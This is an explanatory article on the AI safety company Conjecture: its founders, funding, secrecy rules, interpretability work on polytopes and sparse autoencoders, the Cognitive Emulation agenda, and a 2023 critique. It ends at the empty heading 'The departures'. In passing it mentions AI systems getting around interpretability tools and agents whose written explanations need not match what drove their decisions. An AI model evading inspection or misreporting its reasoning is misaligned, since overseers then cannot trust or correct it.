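# Conjecture and its founders: Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour

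## How Conjecture was founded and who paid for it

Conjecture was a for-profit company in London that worked on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it in April 2022, with Leahy as chief executive. By March 2026 it was closing. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large AI models and gave them away. Alfour came from theoretical computer science and the cryptocurrency business. The founders expected very capable AI within years and thought nobody yet knew how to control it.

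Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and researchers disagree widely about how near it is. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, at which AI is far more capable than any person or human organisation.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. This is difficult because developers train the system on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and a system that behaves well on the examples may still behave badly elsewhere.

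A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters to predict the next piece of a text. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, translate and write code. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could do things that smaller models of much the same design could not. Many researchers took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, the view that more size, data and computing power would greatly improve the technology without new ideas. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the parameters private, so outsiders could use the model but not examine its internals.

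### EleutherAI and the case for giving models away

In 2019, when OpenAI was holding back the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, Leahy built a similar model while still a student. Safety researchers persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent, so he didn't.

A year later, Leahy changed his position. In July 2020 he, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on the chat platform Discord to openly reproduce GPT-3. Leahy still had free use of Google's specialised AI chips from the GPT-2 project, and the pandemic had given everyone spare time. EleutherAI (2021) wrote in a history of its first year that its members had not expected to get very far.

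OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers began by compiling their own, about 800 gigabytes of writing from many sources. They called it the Pile and published a paper about it online on 1 January 2021. They released GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They had left both versions unreleased for months because they thought nobody would care about models so small, but people did. In June 2021 another member, Ben Wang, released GPT-J-6B, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size.

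GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, came out on 9 February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors for free in exchange for public thanks and a promise to publish the result. Black announced both GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B to EleutherAI's members and is listed first on the publications that describe them. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in the world at its release, according to EleutherAI, but it had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

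The people behind this work called AI safety one of the most important problems of the age, and others repeatedly asked them how the work fitted with that view. Leahy answered on the group's blog (InfoQ, 2021). His first argument was that safety researchers needed large models to study. Interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, requires access to the network's parameters, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Models of GPT-3's size had caused no catastrophe, he said, so researchers could learn from them before anyone built something truly dangerous.

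He also thought secrecy came too late. In the post, EleutherAI estimated that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 happened as soon as OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that such a simple method worked. After that, any group with enough money could copy it, and several were doing so. On machine-written propaganda, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, saying that society had coped with doctored pictures without banning the software. Leahy similarly told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not", and that release would at least let academics study the technology. But EleutherAI would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

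One weakness of the argument is that if anyone could get the technology anyway, releasing it did little good as well as little harm, unless it helped people who could not have got it otherwise. Leahy in effect claimed that it helped academics without money, which is plausible because a university group in 2021 could not have trained such a model itself. Later events also partly supported the claim that the technology would have spread anyway. By the end of 2022, by EleutherAI's own count, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped to a three-way tie for sixth among freely available models. But the count doesn't show how much EleutherAI's code, data and example hastened the development of the others.

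### From volunteers to a company

Leahy found that he could not get people to do the boring parts of research without paying them, because volunteers worked on what interested them. He came to think that the hardest problems needed a more structured organisation. An open chat server was also an awkward place to discuss findings that might be dangerous to spread.

He had met Alfour on that server. Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a podcast interview with Alfour, begins with his background in theoretical computer science, the new programming language he worked on straight after university, and then his successful French crypto consultancy. Alfour had long expected AI to speed up technical progress, but he grew worried about catastrophe only after trying GPT-3, and he joined EleutherAI after studying the subject. He says in the interview that before he was interested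 in AI safety, he already feared that technology was outrunning the institutions meant to manage it, and he sees AI as making that problem arrive all at once.

Conjecture's *Our Story* dates the founding to March 2022, and EleutherAI's retrospective gives the same month for the launch, but other accounts put the start in late 2021. The earlier date may refer to preparation, since the three founders started out with five employees in a cramped rented office. The investment firm Plural lists Alfour as chief operating officer and Black as chief technology officer, but other accounts give different titles, and the announcement of 8 April 2022 describes all three only as founders.

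In that announcement, Conjecture (2022) explained why a safety laboratory should be a for-profit company with products on the market. It said that a company can raise investment quickly, and that appealing to more investors makes it easier to choose those who support its purpose and to promise researchers several years of secure work on their own ideas. The founders kept complete control so that no investor could redirect the company. In an interview that year, Leahy added that revenue could sustain the work over the long term and that companies found it easier to hire.

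This kind of control protects founders from being overruled, but it doesn't make investors put in more money, and Conjecture ran short early. In the same interview, Leahy said he already had people he wanted to hire, projects for them and managers to supervise them, but not the funds.

### The research plan

The announcement described three lines of research. One was a new view of language models as simulators that can produce many different characters and kinds of text, rather than the usual view of them as agents with their own goals. If the simulator view is right, different safety questions become urgent. The team also hoped it would help predict how larger models would behave.

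The second line of research was interpretability that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Conjecture's examples were finding and editing a single fact inside a model, and training one language model to label the internal parts of another. The third was a historical and philosophical survey of approaches to alignment, including any that the field had dropped too soon. Adam Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was to run an incubator for newcomers with their own ideas.

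Leahy and his colleagues considered themselves close in spirit to Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory. Like the AI company Anthropic, they were interested in interpretability and believed in scaling. They promised to train and study state-of-the-art models without advancing what such models could do. That promise shaped the company's products and its rules on secrecy.

### Investors, money and products

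The announcement named seven backers. Nat Friedman had run the software platform GitHub, and Daniel Gross was an investor who had co-founded a start-up accelerator. Patrick and John Collison founded the payments company Stripe, and Andrej Karpathy was an AI researcher who had co-founded OpenAI. The other two, Arthur Breitman and Sam Bankman-Fried, came from cryptocurrency, Alfour's old industry. SALT's *Arthur Breitman* identifies Breitman as co-founder of the Tezos blockchain, and Bankman-Fried founded the exchange FTX.

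FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after the announcement. Conjecture had not published how much any backer contributed, so it is hard to tell how much funding it lost from Bankman-Fried. The total it raised is also uncertain. According to one outside account, Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Another figure in circulation is $25 million, and the two may cover different periods.

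Ian Hogarth invested through Plural for commercial reasons. He thought people would prefer the safer and better-aligned model, other things being equal, so alignment should become a key feature of advanced AI. If he was right, a company could sell safety and would not have to finance it as a charity. Plural's account of the investment does not include the amount, the date, or what happened to the stake when Hogarth began leading the UK government's AI taskforce in 2023. Holding a stake in an AI company while in that post is an obvious potential conflict of interest.

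Leahy had modest products in mind. He thought that GPT-3 had made possible a wide range of profitable software that hardly anyone had begun to build, and that most of it would be dull subscription tools that help a business with some internal task. By selling such tools, a company that feared faster AI progress could make money from existing models without adding to that progress. Conjecture later described its business as building its own language models, and systems around them for corporate customers who wanted software that behaved predictably.

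### The rules on secrecy

On 29 July 2022 Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading, but Conjecture used the term only for findings that could bring AGI sooner. The founders expected to come across such findings by accident. For example, someone studying how a model works may notice a way to make it train faster.

The rules barred staff from sharing code that speeds up training. Staff also could not let outsiders learn that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a speed-up technique that was already published, because the interest alone would draw attention to the technique.

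Conjecture justified this strictness with a calculation. If 30 people know the company's secrets, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping them all, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. That chance rises to 74 percent if each person is 99 percent reliable, and falls to 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. Having trustworthy staff is therefore not enough if everyone knows everything, and the remedy is to tell fewer people.

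Each new project began with a conversation between its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy. They went through what information the project covered, in what form it already existed, who knew of it and who needed to, and then chose one of three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know. They could tell colleagues that they worked on something secret, and nothing else.
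- **Private:** members of stated groups could know, for example everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another laboratory, but nobody could publish it.
- **Public:** anyone could know, though staff were still to use discretion.

Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Work that might conceivably improve AI capabilities was to start as secret by default. Every member of a project and the coordinator had to agree before it could move from secret to private. Making a private project public required the unanimous agreement of its members and the approval of a strong majority of trusted researchers outside the company. Every existing member of a secret project could object to adding someone, but Leahy made the final decision.

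Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Accidental leaks were treated differently, and the company asked staff to report them quickly. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate and had to be open about the decision with the people who knew the secret. If Leahy himself was suspected, Alfour would decide.

Secrecy by default looked like a reversal coming from a founder of EleutherAI, and a reader of the April announcement asked whether it was one. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never published everything, and that secrecy mainly gave Conjecture time to think, because nobody can take back a publication. Conjecture would not routinely release its models, but might do so case by case. The two positions are compatible because the defence of open models concerned a method OpenAI had already revealed, while the new policy concerned discoveries that perhaps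 nobody else had made yet.

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy had a drawback, because most research ideas are not solutions and are valuable only for the thinking they prompt in other people. The rules also gave Leahy a great deal of power. He knew every secret, could veto anyone's admission to one, and ruled on suspected leaks. The trusted outsiders were the main external check. The candidates included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, but Conjecture was still waiting for them to confirm when it published the policy.

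## From interpretability to Cognitive Emulation, and the company's end

Conjecture began with interpretability, where it met a well-known obstacle. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and another in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists and also to words like "small" and "tired".

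### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur in a picture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's researchers used very small networks and artificial data to show that superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once.

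Suppose two neurons have to store three features. Their outputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each feature gets a direction 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature can be read back by multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the results.

If only the first feature is present, the point is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly pass such numbers through a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. That leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme works only if the features rarely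 occur together. It also explains the confusing neurons, since the first neuron has a nonzero output for each of the three features.

### The polytope lens

Many researchers respond to superposition by treating directions, rather than single neurons, as the basic units of a network. Black and colleagues thought this was incomplete, because what a direction means can depend on the strength of the activity along it. For example, if one neuron passes its input on unchanged and another first subtracts 1, an input of 1.5 gives outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. Doubling the input gives outputs of 3 and 2, which point in a different direction, so the next layer may respond as if to a different feature. When the team strengthened an image classifier's internal activity for a picture of a cougar, without changing its direction, the classifier began labelling the picture a cheetah.

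Their alternative starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. Each neuron divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. Two neurons can divide it into four regions, and a real network divides it into an enormous number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes. No neuron switches inside a polytope, so the network applies a single linear formula there. The team labelled each polytope with a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons were on. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one digit and usually apply similar formulas, so the team proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

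To test this, they first sorted the internal activity of an image classifier and a small language model into clusters. Most clusters had one recognisable subject, such as a kind of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Clustering the strings of ones and zeros also worked. These results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because nearby points should have similar meanings under almost any theory of how networks work. The team also found that directions extracted with a standard method mostly had a single meaning, so the problem with directions was perhaps smaller than the argument required.

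A better test was to count the boundaries between pairs of pictures, adjusting for the distance between them. Black and colleagues found more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in the later layers. It was absent from an untrained network, so the extra boundaries between classes evidently came from training.

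They had also predicted that, as they scaled the activity up or down, the classifier would change its answer where boundaries were dense. This was only partly right. They found a dense shell of boundaries as they scaled down to zero, but when they scaled up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries. They were left unsure whether the approach was worth the effort. Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but nobody had a way to turn billions of them into a list of features that a person could understand one at a time.

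### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge went back to directions and looked for a simple way to find them. They published the results as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do so with a combination of only a few entries from a learned dictionary of directions. If *x* is the activity of the network under study, the autoencoder computes

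c = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dc

Here *c* lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, the columns of *D* are the entries themselves, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|cᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the active entries' strengths, weighted by λ.

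In the earlier example, the three directions can reconstruct the point (1, 0) perfectly in more than one way. One is to use the first direction at strength 1. Another is to use the first at strength 2 and the other two at strength 1 each, which also works because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the simpler reconstruction has the lower penalty.

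The team first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated 512 random feature directions in a space of 256 dimensions and built each data point from a few of them. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to occur together. They then matched every true feature with the most similar learned direction and averaged the similarities.

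The autoencoder recovered almost all the true features when λ was roughly between 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. This surprised the authors, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong features.

The results were much less clear on a real language model. The team trained a small one on Wikipedia text and, since nobody knew its true features, relied on indirect signs of success. One sign was whether dictionaries of different sizes matched, and they often didn't. The team also estimated, very tentatively, that the model had over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. One author later regretted publishing that number because readers took it too seriously, and suspected that the team hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough.

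The same author found that the penalty itself makes the autoencoder underestimate how active each feature is. A reader replied with the example of trying to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, the best guess is 1.5.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, but *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result on artificial data and released code for it. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also reproduced the result. In 2023 two teams successfully applied the method to real language models. One of the Conjecture authors supervised the first team. The second, at Anthropic, broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

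Conjecture deserves only part of the credit for this, since a researcher at Anthropic told the authors soon after publication that people there were already working on something very similar. The author who reviewed the report afterwards guessed that it had sped up this line of work by 0.1 to 4 months. That estimate seems fair, and such a speedup is a good result for an unfinished report.

Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool, though there are doubts about what they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported similar quality scores for trained language models and models with random parameters, so a good score does not prove that the model learned the features. Like Conjecture's earlier work, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

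### The company's verdict on its first eight months

One of the founders' three original lines of research, the simulator view of language models, became a widely read essay called *Simulators*. *Simulators* compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to objects that obey those laws. On this view, the model can write a convincing liar without having the liar's aims, so safety researchers should ask which characters a model produces and whether further training turns it into an agent with goals of its own.

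Refine, the incubator for new alignment researchers, ran once, with five participants. Most said its main benefit was immersion in the field. It did not produce the radically different research agendas Conjecture had hoped for, and the company dropped it.

In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published on 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They wanted results that let people do something they could not do before, and by that standard they judged the practical use of polytopes "negligible". *Simulators* was popular, but it had taken months and experienced researchers had not found it helpful.

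They blamed some of this on their own habits. They had spent months making their research easy for funders to follow, and had polished papers for too long, partly because they feared embarrassment. They now planned to run short experiments and publish rough results quickly. Because money for alignment research was scarce, they also planned to build products sooner, and Conjecture gave up its broad portfolio to look for a single agenda that would unite its work.

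The sparse autoencoder report came out a few weeks later, under the new policy of publishing quickly, and became the most useful result of this early research. It also gave Conjecture a reason to move on. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge warned that extracting a large model's features might take more resources than training the model, and they found it increasingly attractive to build models without superposition in the first place. Conjecture went further in its next agenda and tried to build the whole system so that people could understand it.

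### Cognitive Emulation

Leahy and Alfour set out the new agenda in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. They wanted to build AI from reasoning steps like those people use. A chess program built this way would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. It would not need to copy the brain's neurons. Engineers could write a step as ordinary code or train a network to do it, as long as the step behaved like the human reasoning it replaced and had no hidden side effects.

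The founders used "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern AI is Magic, and so is much human intuition. They accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but they wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. They compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any code that gives up this protection.

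The main goal of Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) was boundedness. Conjecture wanted to know what a system could not do before running it, and to keep its abilities within the human range, because society has long experience of people's failings and its laws and institutions assume human limits. Developers of ordinary language models find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. As a test of CoEm, the founders said that any organisation that relies on people should be able to replace some of them with CoEm systems without much change in how the organisation behaves.

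Such a system might check an invoice as follows. Ordinary code fetches a supplier's invoice and the matching order. A language model reads the scanned invoice and extracts three numbers: 40 chairs, £25 each, £1,100 in total. Code checks that each number appears on the page, multiplies 40 by 25 and finds that the supplier has charged £100 too much. Under a written rule, any discrepancy above £50 goes to an employee. The language model then drafts a polite query to the supplier, which the employee can edit and send.

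The system keeps a causal trace, a record of the steps that led to its answer. If the answer is wrong, the employee can see whether the model misread a number or someone wrote a bad rule. The system also has a known limit, since none of its parts can make a payment and so no mistake by the language model can cause one. A general-purpose agent with access to the company's bank account and an instruction to deal with the invoice might do the job just as well, but its written explanation need not match what produced its decision, and whether it stayed within limits would depend largely on how it behaved.

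This aim differs from aligning an AGI, which would have to pursue the right goals even when nobody was watching it. A CoEm system would only have to stay within its limits while a careful person used it. The founders did not consider this a complete solution, but they hoped to use such systems to speed up alignment research and so get through the most dangerous period before anyone deployed an AGI.

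They took no credit for the individual ideas, and named Paul Christiano among the people who had proposed something similar. Alfour and Christiano had debated their main disagreements about alignment in December 2022, two months before the proposal came out, and Conjecture published the discussion.

### From the proposal to cognitive software

Conjecture later presented CoEm as a way to automate office work. Its *Cognitive Emulation* web page contrasted CoEm with the usual path, in which a company trains one very general model, makes it as powerful as possible, and gives it tools and open access to the world. Conjecture would instead train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly as components, and assemble them into reliable routines for real workflows, with simple workflows helping to build harder ones.

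The company's roadmap for 2025 and beyond called this cognitive software. Its themes were runaway complexity, the ageing of software and where a machine's conclusions come from. Any large program has these problems, and a business might pay to solve them even if it didn't care about superintelligence.

The 2023 proposal contained no experiments. In line with its infohazard policy, Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. Outsiders therefore could not check how often a CoEm system gave the right answer, what it cost to run, or whether its bounds held. Several readers asked for a concrete research path, and one complained that the proposal listed desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them.

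### Three objections

**The parts are opaque.** A CoEm system that uses language models still contains networks that nobody understands. Conjecture replied that it would keep the Magic small and mark where it was. This works for the invoice, because code can check the numbers the model reads. It works less well when the hard part of a task is a judgement that only the model can make. If the system has to decide whether a scientific argument is sound, the trace may show little more than the model's answer.

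One reader guessed that Conjecture would use interpretability to replace the opaque parts bit by bit, and doubted that interpretability research was ready. The best result they had studied in depth explained only a very simple one-layer model. Another reader thought the plan was for general intelligence to emerge from many small parts interacting. If so, knowing the limits of each part would not be enough to know the limits of the whole.

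**Ordinary models may win.** Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI was slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a lot of specialised human work, and ordinary models to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became far stronger. The comparison rather supports the critics, because the method with less human design won. One reader thought Conjecture had started years too late. Another pointed to the human genome project, where a competitor using a different technology started about seven years later and finished at around the same time.

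A third reader asked what would happen if CoEm could not compete, and whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban the alternatives. The proposal did not cover this. The case for CoEm rested on safety, which gives a company that wants the most capable system little reason to accept a slower method. The later sales pitch, that businesses want predictable software, is a partial answer, but it applies much better to routine work than to the race to build AGI. Without a law against faster methods, CoEm could at best have been a safer product alongside the systems built with them.

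**Users can remove the bounds.** Someone could give the invoice system access to the bank account, or run its components in a loop that keeps setting itself new tasks. AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's models in such a loop, became popular within weeks of the proposal, and Leahy discussed it alongside CoEm in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The founders had conceded in a footnote that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster, and that CoEm was meant only to make it possible to avoid one.

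That is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan to speed up alignment research enormously. A system with human abilities could do that only by working much faster than people or by running as many copies. Ten thousand tireless researchers who share everything they learn would be outside the range of human experience, even if each one alone were within it. The founders themselves did not expect human thinking to stay reliable under extreme conditions.

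Another reader doubted that even the human range was safe, since nobody has worked out how to stop the leaders of powerful companies from acting recklessly. Someone else answered that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. Both are right, but that progress took generations, and the founders expected AGI within years.

### The closing

One reader of the 2023 proposal lowered their expectations of Conjecture because of it. They argued that a small laboratory is valuable mainly for work that others can use, such as its interpretability research, whereas CoEm would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Other researchers were building on the sparse autoencoder work within a year, which supports the reader's point about small laboratories. Conjecture never had the success that the reader thought CoEm needed. In a March 2026 retrospective, Leahy announced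 that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI.

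## The 2023 critique and the staff who left

On 12 June 2023, four months after the Cognitive Emulation proposal, two people writing as "Omega" posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites that many alignment researchers read. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety research.

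One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. The other was not technical but knew the EA community. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing would harm them professionally, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. They were reviewing large safety organisations one at a time and had already covered Redwood Research. They used published research, news articles and interviews, and talked to employees and other well-informed people. They sent a draft to a small group of experienced alignment researchers and to Conjecture, whose reply they published in full.

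Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It also said most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about 15 people who recommended grants and with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Bankman-Fried. Omega denied this but removed two details that might have come from those discussions. They said more than 90 percent of the post was based on public information and their own impressions.

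Some of those impressions came from private conversations, so readers could check much less than 90 percent. They could check Omega's claims about Conjecture's publications, Leahy's GPT-2 project and EleutherAI, but the claims about Leahy's dealings with investors and officials, and about how his team took criticism, depended on unnamed people.

### The research

Omega considered most of Conjecture's published research low quality. In the first version of the critique, they rated all of it together as worth a workshop paper at best, a lower standard than a conference paper. After revisions, they said it did not meet the workshop standard either.

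The critics concentrated on *Simulators*, the polytope work and the infohazard policy, three outputs that Conjecture's leaders had been proud of in 2022. They said the policy resembled the way hedge funds keep their teams apart, so it showed nothing about research ability. In the other two they found unclear hypotheses and little evidence, some of which looked cherry-picked. They preferred the work of Redwood, which had similar funding and had also hired many people new to the field. They also said that nobody senior at Conjecture had a record like that of Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a method of training AI from human preferences before founding the Alignment Research Center.

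Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It complained that Omega had not engaged with its current direction. Omega answered, correctly, that there was little public information about Cognitive Emulation.

In the comments, a reader, Marius, defended the company's approach, arguing that it was looking for a rare big success, had labelled most of its posts as preliminary, and had begun to work faster after its early disappointments. Another reader, Rohin, replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success. Omega later calculated that $10 million pays for 33 person-years of work at $300,000 a year, which is enough to try several approaches. But Marius thought that only about eight people had worked on the public research. In the 15 months since the founding, they would have done about ten person-years of work, or less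 because some had other duties.

Someone who had known the founders in EleutherAI's early days also found the research record too thin to recommend the company. They praised two posts, one on polytopes and one on how AI systems might get around interpretability tools. *Simulators* disappointed them because its core idea dated from mid-2021 and still lacked technical quality a year later. They found the attack on Leahy's character unpersuasive, but admitted to being his friend.

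### Profit and growth

The founders held most of Conjecture's voting shares, and venture capital firms owned about a third of the company. Omega expected those investors to press for profits. Omega estimated that about a third of the staff already worked on products. Conjecture had launched one, a transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023. Omega thought Verbalize was no more powerful than free software such as OpenAI's Whisper, though a commenter noted that it could tell speakers apart, which Whisper could not do without additional tools.

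Omega worried that competition would pull Conjecture into the race to build stronger AI. If Conjecture found a profitable product, a competitor could copy it using a better model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train an equally good model itself or pay a rival for access, which would help finance the race. Omega suggested a legal arrangement that would pass the founders' votes to an independent board if the company grew past a certain value or AGI seemed close.

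Omega thought Leahy had already sped up the AI race once. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server, and Stability had then raised $100 million and released powerful image generators that anyone could use. In February 2023 Mostaque said EleutherAI had in effect split in two, with one part working on capabilities at Stability and the other working on alignment at Conjecture. Omega still thought Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

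Conjecture replied that Omega was blaming the wrong people. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, without any pressure from investors, and that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. Omega answered that other companies' faults did not remove their concerns about Conjecture. Conjecture never answered Omega's question about what it would do if safe products failed to pay for its research.

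Omega also criticised Conjecture for hiring too quickly. They counted four people in late 2021 and at least 22 by June 2023, most of whom had joined in 2022. According to Conjecture's history, the original group had eight people, including the founders. Omega argued that a start-up should stay small until it has found something worth scaling up, because a big team is harder to redirect and people defend their existing projects. Growth had slowed in 2023, apparently for lack of money, after a funding round aimed at EA investors largely failed.

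Conjecture's reply did not mention hiring. One reader took the opposite view from Omega, that Cognitive Emulation needed more people and money to have a chance.

### Leahy's trustworthiness

The most serious charge was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most convincing. An unnamed, experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. Omega said that other sources, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations, confirmed this.

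Marius had asked current and former staff, who said Leahy was open with investors about wanting to prevent a catastrophe. Both accounts may be true, since Leahy could have mentioned safety and still left the impression that products came first. Conjecture's public announcement had described the research and the products, so an investor who read it would have known about both.

Another charge concerned the GPT-2 copy Leahy made as a student, which he announced in June 2019 as a reproduction of the largest version. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Leahy's model scored 43.79. OpenAI's largest version scored 18.34, and even its smallest, with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 29.41.

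Leahy later admitted that his testing code was flawed, that he had let training and test data mix, and that his samples came from a model only halfway through training. He wrote that he "got cold feet" and "acted rashly". He released the full model on 13 November 2019, a week after OpenAI released its own.

Omega saw the episode as a sign of carelessness that Leahy had not outgrown. They also thought his changes of mind about releasing models made it hard to rely on Conjecture's secrecy, which he could end whenever he liked. One commenter objected that people should be free to change their minds without losing others' trust. Omega replied that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or explanation.

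Conjecture replied that Omega had turned mistakes Leahy had admitted publicly into evidence of low integrity, and had written nothing positive about him. Omega softened the section and made his admission clearer. The 2019 episode is weak evidence about how he ran a company four years later, especially since he corrected the record himself. The claim about investors would matter much more if true, but outsiders could not check it.

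### Officials and other researchers

According to Omega, Conjecture had presented itself to government as more respected in AI safety than it was, and its outreach was losing goodwill among policymakers. Omega also feared that alarmist interviews would make the risk of human extinction less believable. They described no specific incident because their sources had asked for confidentiality.

When a reader asked what Omega meant by expertise, Omega answered that Conjecture's research was worse than that of several other groups. A researcher at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety, replied that this was the wrong test for someone advising a government. The researcher said an adviser should have thought hard about the problem and know the range of opinion in the field, and that Leahy did reasonably well by that standard. This seems right, since ministers rarely need advice on neural network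 experiments. Another reader thought alarm could be useful and cited Linus Pauling, the chemist who sued the US government over nuclear tests and may have made milder calls for disarmament sound moderate.

Conjecture thought the real cause of the critique was a disagreement about strategy. It had criticised people in EA for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and believed the resulting friction had led to attacks on its reputation. Omega said those views had not influenced the critique.

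Omega had also heard that Conjecture's staff often answered criticism with a stream of weak arguments or suggested that the critic had hidden motives. Omega wanted Conjecture to submit work to peer review, which it had never done. Conjecture responded that it had a standing offer to debate anyone in public, but had sometimes refused private debates with people who would not go on the record. Omega said they had no time for a public debate.

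*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the EA Forum, objected to the critics' anonymity. It accepted anonymity for whistleblowers but argued that people accused of bad character should be able to face their accusers. In *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter called Oli strongly disagreed with the critique but considered its discussion of character the most important part, because the collapse of FTX had shown that prominent people needed more scrutiny. The non-technical author admitted in *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception* that readers had been much more critical than expected. Omega had chosen some reviewers because they were likely to disagree, but those reviewers had background knowledge that many readers lacked.

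### What Omega recommended

The critique ended with four recommendations:

- People should generally choose most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture as a place to work.
- Conjecture should take care in its dealings with important stakeholders and represent its place in the field accurately.
- Conjecture should receive no more funding until it had addressed the key concerns, and EA funders should also insist on a robust governance structure.
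- The AI safety and EA communities should reflect on how far they wanted to legitimise Conjecture in the meantime, for example by inviting it to career fairs or letting it sponsor training programmes.

Omega still encouraged people to read Conjecture's research and debate its staff in public. Omega advised the company to stop hiring junior staff until it found a research direction worth expanding, and to consider shrinking.

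The first recommendation was originally an unqualified warning against working at Conjecture. Within four days, Omega softened it and added that the company might suit a few people who believed in Cognitive Emulation, needed little mentoring and could resist pressure to work on capabilities. Marius had thought a public warning like the original needed very strong evidence. Rohin disagreed, arguing that every organisation advertises itself but almost nobody gains by warning people away, so if warnings had to meet a higher standard, applicants would hear only the favourable side. Marius came to agree.

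### The departures

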